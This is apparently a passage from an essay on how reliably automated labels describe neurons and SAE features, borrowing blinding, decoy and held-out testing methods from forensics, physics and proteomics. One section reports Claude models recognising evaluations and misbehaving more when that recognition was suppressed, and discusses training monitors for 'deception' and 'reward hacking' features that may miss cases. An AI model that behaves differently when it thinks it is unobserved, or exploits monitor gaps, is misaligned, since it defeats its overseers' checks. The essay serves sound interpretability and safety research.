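Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation or detection score, but sampling different passages from the same collection of text almost completely changed which units scored well. The ten best units in one sample had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Two random samples from the same collection should give similar results, though a unit might reasonably score differently on computer code and on Wikipedia.

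Average scores hid the problem, just as totals could hide it for Rorschach codes. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A team that publishes a list of its best-labeled units should therefore score them on several draws of text.

The fuzzing results are hard to reconcile with research from 2024, in which fuzzing had a correlation of 0.69 with scores from people, higher than simulation (0.60) or detection (0.59). Under classical test theory, a correlation that high requires a reliability of at least 0.69², or about 0.48, and fuzzing didn't reach that under any of the changes in the table. Fuzzing was probably more reliable in the 2024 setup, so researchers need to check a score's reliability in their own setup.

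### High scores for wrong labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of GPT-4's neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing examples of what each label described, then checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large collection of text for words on which the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered them.

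On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that matched their labels (precision), and the labels covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired (recall). The neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about Thursday.

F1 combines the two figures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

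The labels had an average F1 of 0.56, and labels paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's labels clearly captured something about the neurons. But among these 300 labels, the original score correlated at only −0.1 with F1. The original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation, but also means that a researcher couldn't have used them to pick out the most accurate labels.

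Huang and colleagues show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score is computed from ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five drawn at random. Only a random passage that contains "2001" could reveal the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

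They also tested whether the labeled neurons affect what GPT-2 XL writes. In their example, the model is given "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers set one neuron to the activation it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024. In the experiments, which included naming capitals and changing verb tense, neurons chosen for their labels mostly had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen for their measured activations on the relevant words had a much larger effect.

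A label can correctly describe what activates a neuron even if the neuron plays no part in these tasks. The result is therefore a reason not to use labels to decide which neurons to edit, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are inaccurate descriptions. The team also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so neurons may be the wrong units for this purpose.

Some labels were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". One described "pizza and related food items", which might mean toppings or all Italian food. A generous judge can match a label like this to almost any passage about eating.

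### Metrics that miss a wrong label

Some labels score high because of the metric used to compare them with a unit's activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. In their example, a unit responds to pets, and the dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either.

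| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a feature that responds to pets, the label "pet" scores no better on recall than "animal", which is too broad, and no better on precision than "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. The earlier crowd studies, which showed people only top-activating images, measured only recall.

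Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two failures into general tests. They started with a correct label and a list of the images that fit it. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the images from the list. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the list by adding random images that don't fit. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change. To pass, a metric had to give a lower score for more than 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations. The table shows some results for real networks.

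| Metric | Score fell after removing images | Score fell after adding images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% of units | 100% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 88% | 60% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |

AUC is the chance that a judge ranks an example that activates the unit above one that doesn't. The only other metrics that passed were cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

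Correlation passed the extra-labels test when the examples were a random sample but failed when half were top-activating, the mix used to score GPT-4's labels. Suppose 50 of 50,000 images fit a label, and the team wrongly marks 50 more as fitting. A sample of 25 top-activating images and 25 random ones will contain none of the wrongly marked images about 97.5% of the time, so the score usually stays the same. Most failures came from rare features like this one. In the simulations, every metric except recall passed the test when a feature occurred in more than 10% of the examples.

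The team also tested the metrics on units whose correct labels are known, such as those in a classifier's last layer. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ordinary correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while correlation computed on top-activating and random examples scored only 0.66.

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient. Even correlation gives "dog" and "fur" the same score for unit 143 if the only furry things in the dataset are dogs.

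### When people and models agree

Researchers often justify a machine judge by showing that it agrees with people. Jin and colleagues had three people repeat the labeling and detection task for 30 SAE directions. For each direction, the annotators read the activating passages, wrote a label and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74 (0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators).

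The two figures are compatible. Each person made 450 predictions, so a match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements. Each disagreement changes a direction's score by 1/15, or about 0.07. The average score was around 0.92, so most directions probably had similar scores, and a few changes could easily alter their order. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to be a good substitute for these annotators when estimating an average, but is less reliable for deciding which direction has the better label.

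How to interpret the 97.3% agreement also depends on how many of the passages activated the directions. If a third did, two judges choosing that many at random would agree 56% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.94. If only 5% did, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.72. Either kappa would indicate good agreement.

However, agreement of this kind doesn't show that the labels are right, because the people and the model saw the same passages. If all 15 activating passages mention round shapes, both will probably write "round shapes" and predict that the direction ignores the eleventh round of a race. If the direction actually responds to the word "round" in every sense, both will be wrong, but the study will still count a match. A more informative study would give each judge a different draw of passages, since van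 der Ben's team found that the draw matters so much.

Judges' errors are also probably not independent, because language models train on overlapping collections of text. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

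In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, people found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 SAE directions. The four larger models' scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with each other, but only 0.77 to 0.84 with a person's. Shared training data could explain the gap, but so could chance, because the person solved only 10 to 20 puzzles per direction, while the models solved 100.

### Finding the faulty step

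A low score doesn't show whether the label is bad or the unit has no clear meaning, and either problem may be present even when the score is high. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps experts sort directions by what went wrong.

| Category | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing |
| Incoherent splitting | The SAE divided one concept arbitrarily between two directions |
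| Noisy activation | The SAE found a direction with no coherent pattern |
| Missed syntax | The labeler overlooked a pattern in spelling or word form |
| Missed context | The labeler overlooked a topic or tone |

One direction responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own direction. The label for "state" was accurate, so an expert could see that the division was arbitrary only by comparing the two directions.

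Three experts used the tool on 16,384 SAE directions from the language model Gemma 2 9B. Three other models had each labeled these directions. Each expert inspected some of the directions, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 directions, and also tried a rule that used only automatic measures.

The automatic rule identified only 10% of the directions with no coherent pattern and classified 58% of those directions as well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87%, depending on the session. This is fairly direct evidence that an automatic procedure can over-read. But the experts identified only 55% to 75% of the well-explained directions, compared with 84% for the rule, so some of the difference may come from the experts applying stricter standards. Averaged over the five categories, F1 was 0.36 for the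 rule and 0.37 to 0.41 for the individual experts.

The reference set isn't independent either, because one of the paper's authors made the final decisions after consulting the reasons that another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave for its own choices. All three sessions put between 43% and 46% of the directions in the noisy category, but nearly all of those judgments came from the classifiers, which did poorly on the reference set.

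The order in which people saw the evidence may also have affected their judgments. One expert read a summary of what the models' labels had in common before looking at the passages, and later changed their ratings of three directions from needing revision to well explained. The other two formed their own hypotheses first and made no such changes. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which a first impression pulls later judgments toward it. Three people are too few to establish this, but hiding a machine's label until a person has written their own takes little effort.

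### Labeled features in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. Some of these tests use labeled features. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its recognition that a situation is a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, these representations became active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

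Suppressing these features showed that they influenced the model's behavior, but it is weaker evidence that their labels are correct. A feature that responds to implausible stories, rather than to tests, might also become active during a staged blackmail scenario, and suppressing it might also make the model talk less about tests. The safety conclusion depends on which description is right. If the researchers suppressed only part of the model's recognition of tests, the model might behave worse in a situation it took to be entirely real. Researchers could test the label by comparing how strongly the feature responds to realistic evaluations and to strange but genuine requests.

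Other claims about a model's internals don't require a label. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Researchers can check this directly, because they know which conversations were evaluations.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to find features that influenced the model's output, but a feature that responds to any text about guilt could still get the same label as one that reflects how the model represents its own actions.

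Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor the model's training, according to *Section 4b* of the same summary. An automated system sampled transcripts and looked for features labeled with concepts such as deception and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. If such a feature is active, someone can read the transcript to check whether the label fits. An inactive feature is less reassuring, because a "deception" feature could miss many cases of deception. The labels that Huang's team checked covered only half of what activated their neurons, and the neurons did not activate on about a third of what the labels described.

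## A procedure for labeling features, step by step

When a company monitors a "deception" feature during training, it relies on a label that a person or a model wrote after reading some examples. The procedure below is for checking such labels. It combines methods from psychology and interpretability research with one from forensic science and one from physics. Most of these methods have some evidence behind them, but nobody has tested them together.

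### The full procedure

1. Draw the units at random from the layer or network that the claim concerns, because hand-picked units, such as the Circuits team's curve detectors, may not be typical.
2. Divide the images or texts into one part for exploring and writing labels and another for testing them, because a label will nearly always fit the examples that suggested it.
3. Write down the claim, the score and the pass mark before anyone opens the testing part, so that nobody can settle doubtful cases in the unit's favor afterwards, as the Circuits team did with unit 379.
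4. Mix in decoys, without telling the labelers how many, because annotators reported a pattern in about a third of their judgments of random sentences.
5. Have at least two people label every page independently and blind, and allow the answer "no clear pattern". People who expected a letter S found one in pure noise.
6. Reveal further information only after the labelers have written down a label and a confidence rating, and record every change. In the DECODE study, the only expert who read a summary of the machine's labels first was also the only one who later upgraded doubtful labels.
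7. Score each label on held-out examples from the unit's full range of activations and from a second dataset, because the apparent theme of a BERT neuron changed with the dataset.
8. Test causal claims by intervention. Neurons that researchers chose by their GPT-4 labels mostly had no more effect on GPT-2 XL's answers than random neurons did.
9. Report the results for every unit in the sample, the labelers' agreement corrected for chance, and the pass rate for each kind of decoy. Two people can agree on 90% of items and still have a kappa of only 0.39.

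Held-out scoring, blind rating and interventions are established practice in interpretability research, although few studies use all three. Researchers who compare networks or methods often sample units at random, while those who present individual units often choose which ones to show. Correcting agreement for chance is standard in psychology but rare for feature labels. Researchers also use random directions and untrained networks as null comparisons, but mostly to judge a whole method rather than to estimate how many labels on a list are false. The new proposals for labels are to make that estimate, set the pass mark in advance, release information gradually and use all nine steps together.

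### Pass marks, decoys and agreement in practice

A team can set the pass mark by running a pilot on the exploring data and finding the score at which about 5% of decoys pass, rather than picking a round number that sounds strict. In a crowd study of five automatic methods, the best method's labels had an average correlation of only 0.19 with their units, so a mark of 0.8 would reject nearly everything.

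Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests using only newly generated images favor labels that are too narrow, such as a label that covers just one of a polysemantic unit's meanings. If a team tests the label "black cat" by generating pictures of black cats, the unit may fire every time, and the team won't learn that it also fires for white cats. The test set therefore needs images that the team chose without reference to the label.

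To make a decoy, a team can take a real unit's activations and shuffle them among the images. The decoy then has top-activating images and a full range of weaker ones, so it can go through the same held-out test as a real unit, but its activations have nothing to do with what the images show. Labelers may notice that a decoy's images are unusually varied, which could change how they label it. In a Houston program that slips mock cases into firearms examiners' work, examiners sometimes spotted the mock cases, and their results changed when they did (Undark, 2026). Random directions are harder to spot, but the team has to count them separately from shuffled decoys.

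Agreement is hard to calculate when people write labels in their own words. One solution is to show a judge pairs of labels, some for the same page and some for different pages, and ask whether the two labels mean the same thing. Suppose the judge says yes to 70% of the same-page pairs and 10% of the different-page pairs. If the 10% is treated as chance agreement, as in kappa, the corrected agreement is (0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.67. Vague labels such as "textures" raise both percentages, so they do little to raise the corrected score.

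### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Fingerprint examiners often interpret smudged prints from crime scenes, and a suspect's clear print can influence what they see. After the Madrid train bombings, FBI examiners wrongly concluded with "100%" certainty that a print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, point out that the examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analyzing each one alone, and that the examiners who checked the result already knew the conclusion. The first examiner had marked seven points on the print from the scene, then reinterpreted five to fit Mayfield's.

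*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a safeguard for DNA testing. A case manager who knows the facts of the case decides what to test. An analyst who doesn't know them interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down which genetic variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor. The analyst then sees the profiles of people whose DNA should be present, such as the victim, and calculates how common a matching profile is in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after recording the result.

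This version let analysts change their first interpretation as much as they liked, provided they documented the changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposed limits on such changes. In its "linear" version, examiners also state how confident they are in each initial judgment. They can revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by another examiner.

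A unit's page of images corresponds to the crime-scene sample. A labeler would first see only the images, without the layer, the dataset's category names or anyone else's label. After writing a label, the labeler would see images that activate the unit more weakly, then the machine's label, and finally the hypothesis and the unit's connections to other units. The record would show which information prompted each change to the label.

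Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) collected such a record in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners’ markup between Analysis and Comparison*, where 170 examiners marked the details of a print before and after seeing a possible match. Examiners added or deleted details in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. In the one false match, the examiner added almost all of the matching details after seeing the second print. Examiners also made changes in most correct matches, so a change alone isn't a sign of error, and one false match is too few to generalize from. But a reviewer with this record can see which conclusions depend on details that the examiner noticed late.

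Good evidence shows that context influences examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines found that confirmation bias had an influence. Computer output can have the same effect. In an experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people thought a face looked more like the culprit's if software had supposedly given it a high similarity score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. This is a good reason to hide a machine's label until people have written their own.

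There is much less evidence that the remedy makes conclusions more accurate. In a reply to Krane and colleagues, the biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how common the bias was in DNA testing, so nobody would be able to tell whether the new rules had helped. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, noted that several of the studies Krane and colleagues cited had tested students instead of professional examiners. OSAC, an American forensic standards organization, still considered it unclear in *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025) whether a second fingerprint examiner is more accurate when unaware of the first one's decision. It knew of no complete, well-designed and published study.

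Forensic scientists have also tried decoys. An examiner compares the print from the scene with a lineup that includes "filler" prints from people who can't be the source. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* reports that this substantially reduced false matches to innocent suspects among mock examiners. It concludes that neither this method nor the standard one was better overall, partly because the lineup was less useful for clearing suspects. Decoys may also make labelers more cautious about real features, so a team should check how many good labels it loses.

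### Blind analysis in physics

In a blind analysis, physicists finish their analysis before they see the answer. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example from the 1930s, when F. G. Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked his machinist to pick an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. Until then, he couldn't know whether his result matched earlier ones, so a match couldn't tempt him to stop looking for errors.

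The KTeV experiment hid its answer with software. The program displayed

hidden value = (1 or −1) × true value + *C*,

where both the sign and the constant *C* were random and secret. Suppose the sign is negative and *C* is 7. A true value of 2 then appears as 5, and a correction that raises the true value to 3 lowers the displayed value to 4. The physicists could see that a correction mattered, but not whether it brought the result closer to what they expected.

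Labelers who can't see each other's labels are independent in the same way as the teams that analyzed data from the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab. The experiment measured how fast muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field, using a clock shifted by a secret amount. According to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022), only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the true frequency. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) describes a second layer of secrecy, in which five teams analyzed the data with different hidden offsets. They could compare results only after each team had finished and others had reviewed its work.

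Some physicists add fake signals to their data, a practice called salting. In a search for dark matter, the CDMSlite team replaced a secret number of recorded events with artificial ones. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) reports that there were 393, of which 105 remained in the signal region after the team applied its selection rules. *End-to-End Data Analysis Methods for the CUORE Experiment* (2025) describes how CUORE, which looks for a rare nuclear decay, creates a fake peak where the real signal would appear by swapping 10% to 12.5% of events with those from another peak. Because the physicists know that some or all of an apparent signal may be fake, they have less reason to adjust the analysis in its favor.

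Teams sometimes discover problems after unblinding. When the LUX dark matter experiment removed its planted events, it found two groups of abnormal events that its rules had let through. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016) reports that the experiment then added two new rules, tuned only on calibration data, and that it did so after unblinding. A labeling team that finds a bug at this stage should likewise fix it and report the change. *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023) describes a stricter approach, in which the team analyzed three versions of its galaxy data without knowing which was real and committed to publishing the outcome without changing the method after unblinding. Labeling teams could do the same by writing their scoring code on three sets of activations, two of them shuffled.

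The evidence of bias in physics is circumstantial. Roodman shows a set of particle lifetime measurements that would agree this closely by chance only 1.5% of the time. This could mean that physicists stopped looking for errors once they had the expected answer. But *On the measurement of cosmological parameters* (2011), which found similar hints in cosmology, suggests that cautious researchers may instead overestimate their uncertainty. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that blinding may solve a problem that doesn't exist, and that it has drawbacks. KTeV, for instance, had to reveal the secret sign early to study its errors fully.

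Golub's doubts are reasonable for physics but less so for labeling, because naming a picture leaves more room for expectations than fitting a number does. Experiments with inkblots, noise and faces have shown directly that people's expectations affect such judgments. Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, complains that published articles often don't explain how strictly the researchers were blind. A paper about labels should say what the team hid, from whom, and until when.

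### Exploring first, confirming later

Some researchers worry that rules like these would stifle discovery. The Circuits team found high-low frequency detectors without looking for them, and a team that had fixed its hypotheses in advance might have ignored them. Golub repeats a story from the physicist Burton Richter, whose team concentrated on removing background events while looking for a rare particle decay. When another laboratory announced that it had found the decay, Richter's team looked at its own data differently and saw a signal that "could have been seen on the first day". Hiding the signal region has a related drawback, according to *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021), because rare kinds of background may go unnoticed until the end.

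The procedure therefore lets researchers use the exploring data without restriction. They can look at weights, layer names and machine labels, invent categories, and change their minds as often as they like. When they have a claim, they write it down and test it on data they haven't seen. Physicists have a similar practice, which *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) calls partial blinding. They develop the analysis on a small part of the data before opening the rest. Roodman notes that the right size for that part is debatable, because a small one may not contain the complications and a large one defeats the purpose of blinding.

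A team that wants to make claims about a whole layer should divide the units as well as the images. In a layer of 1,000 units, it might explore 200 and then draw 100 at random from the other 800 for the blind test. If a label fails and the team finds a better one by looking at the test images, that counts as exploration, and the new label needs to be tested on fresh images. The team can publish untested labels if it marks them as hypotheses.

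### Twenty dumbbells in a row

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 images, of which 100 show dumbbells. A unit fires on 1,000 images, and its top 20 all show dumbbells. Two labelers independently write "dumbbell" with full confidence.

Across the whole dataset, the unit fires on 90 images with dumbbells and 910 without. It stays silent on 10 images with dumbbells and 98,990 without. As a dumbbell detector, it has a recall of 90%, because it fires on 90 of the 100 dumbbell images, but a precision of only 9%, because 910 of its 1,000 activations are on something else. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires.)

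The labelers saw a real connection. Dumbbells appear in 0.1% of all images and 9% of those that activate the unit, so they are 90 times as common there. But the labelers wrongly assumed that the other 980 activating images resembled the top 20. Blinding and a second labeler couldn't have prevented this error, because both people saw the same unrepresentative page.

The choice of score matters too. Predicting from the label whether the unit will fire on each image is correct 99.1% of the time, but predicting that it never fires would be correct 99.0% of the time. Correlation, a score that passed Oikarinen's tests, is only about 0.28 if we count each activation as on or off.

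The team could have easily discovered the problem by looking at a random 100 of the 1,000 activating images, since only about nine would show dumbbells. Checking recall takes more effort because a random sample of 1,000 images from the dataset would contain only about one dumbbell image. The team has to search for dumbbell images by category or text and see how many activate the unit.

The 910 other images are also the best source for a new label. Suppose 700 of them show a hand gripping a bar, such as a handlebar or a railing, and so do 80 of the 90 dumbbell images. The label "hand gripping a bar" would then have a precision of 78%. To find its recall, the team would have to count the images of hands gripping bars that do not activate the unit. The team should also test images of dumbbells lying on the floor and of empty hands to find out whether the dumbbell or the hand matters, which DeepDream's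 pictures of dumbbells did not settle.

Alternatively, the team could keep the label "dumbbell" but apply it only to strong activations. If the 50 strongest activations all come from dumbbells, a threshold just below them gives the label a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. That might be enough for someone who needs only an occasional reliable signal, but the published label would have to include the threshold.

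### How decoys limit the share of false labels

Suppose a team mixes 100 units with 100 decoys. The labelers confidently name 80 of the units, but they also name 60 of the decoys, so the 80 names alone don't show that the labeling succeeded. The team then tests all 140 labels on held-out examples, and the labels for 50 units and five decoys pass.

| | Units | Decoys | Decoys divided by units |
|---|---|---|---|
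| Labelers gave a name | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Label passed the held-out test | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The last column gives an estimated upper limit on the share of the units' labels that are false. This limit fell from three in four before the test to about one in ten afterwards.

The method comes from proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, in which software matches measurements of protein fragments to known sequences. *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics* explains that researchers also search a decoy database of shuffled or reversed sequences that don't occur in nature. Any match there is presumably wrong, so the number of decoy matches indicates how many matches to the known sequences are wrong. If the numbers of units and decoys differ, the team has to divide the two pass rates instead of the counts.

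The result is an upper limit because it assumes that all 100 units are as likely as decoys to get a false label. Suppose 50 of the units have a clear feature that the labelers always label correctly. Only the other 50 can then get false labels, and at the decoys' rate of 60%, 30 of them will. The total is still 80 labels, but the false share is 30 / 80, or about 38%, instead of 75%.

Even 100 decoys give an imprecise estimate. Five passes are compatible with a long-run pass rate of about 2% to 11%, so the true limit could be as high as 23% rather than 10%.

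A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes false labels are equally likely for units and decoys. *False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum* identifies the same assumption in proteomics. Researchers in that field didn't agree on exactly how to apply the method, as Jeong, Kim and Bandeira (2012) observed in *False discovery rates in spectral identification*. Shuffled decoys have varied images, whereas a real unit's images may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the unit, as the sentences that activated BERT's neurons did. Labelers may therefore find more false themes in real units than the decoys suggest. The estimate also omits labels that attribute a real pattern to the wrong cause, because decoys don't reveal those errors.

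### A version for small teams

A small team can run a reduced version in about a day. One person writes down the claim and the pass mark, draws 20 units at random, makes 20 decoys by shuffling activations, and puts the 40 pages in random order under meaningless file names. Two others each label all 40 pages independently, which takes two hours at three minutes a page.

A language model, or a person who hasn't seen the pages, then tests the labels. For each label, this judge sees 20 held-out images, ten drawn at random from those that activate the unit and ten from those that don't, and uses the label to predict which are which. If the pass mark is 15 correct answers, a label that leaves the judge guessing will pass only about 2% of the time. The label "dumbbell" from the first example would fail, because only about one of the ten activating images would show a dumbbell. The judge would get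 that image and the ten inactive ones right, for a score of about 11.

With two labelers and 40 pages, there are at most 80 labels and 1,600 predictions. At four or five seconds per prediction, the predictions take one person about two hours. The team then reports how many units and decoys passed, and how often the two labelers agreed.

This version omits the second dataset and the interventions, so the team should claim only to have described what activates the units in one dataset. It also estimates the decoy rate only roughly, since the long-run rate could be as high as 14% even if none of the 20 decoys pass. A team with time for one more check should find ten new images that fit each label and count how many activate the unit, because the basic test can't measure how often the unit fails to activate on images that fit its label.

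### Expertise, concepts without names, and cost

The procedure delays information about a unit's layer and connections instead of withholding it, because this information is relevant to the label. Someone familiar with it could recognize a feature that a stranger would miss. Forensic scientists similarly argue that context helps them reach more accurate decisions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites a reply from William Thompson, who modeled what happens when irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches. He found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. His model doesn't show how often this happens, and it concerns irrelevant information, unlike a unit's connections.

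Experts also keep most of their influence under blinding, because they choose the claim, design the tests and write the labels. *Measurement of \Omega_m, \Omega_{\Lambda} from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae* makes this point about astronomy, where blinding only prevents the unconscious misuse of particular information. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argue that blinding even helps creativity by exposing researchers to patterns they didn't expect. Limiting experts' influence may matter little for feature images, since people with relevant experience did not predict activations from them significantly better than lay people did.

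Golub quotes a more specific objection from Klein and Roodman, two advocates of blinding, who wrote that none of their techniques suits an analysis in which people inspect events one by one. Labelers have to inspect images this way, so a team can't hide the data from them as KTeV hid its result. But the team can hide where the images came from and what anyone hopes to find in them, which is closer to what forensic laboratories do.

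A network may also have learned a concept that people have no word for. Two careful labelers might then describe the same real feature differently, and their low agreement would make it look like noise. A team can handle this by testing recognition separately from naming. If people can consistently predict which new images activate a unit, they have learned something about it, even if one calls the feature "blurry on one side" and another calls it "edge of a close object". The team can then invent a name, as Olah's group did with "high-low frequency detector", and define it with examples from the exploring data. Next, the team measures whether new labelers agree when they apply the definition to held-out images. If they don't, the unit should stay unlabeled, though it may still have a feature.

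Cost has been an obstacle to blinding in forensic science. OSAC describes blind verification as costly for laboratories, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025) says very few laboratories have successfully introduced significant measures against bias. Labeling is much easier to blind, because a script can rename the files and shuffle the decoys, and crowd workers have tested labels for $0.72 each. A team also doesn't need to test every label. If an SAE has 65,536 directions, a random sample of 200 is enough to estimate the pass rate to within about seven percentage points. But a sample doesn't show which untested labels are wrong, so any label that people will rely on individually, such as "deception" in a safety monitor, needs its own test.
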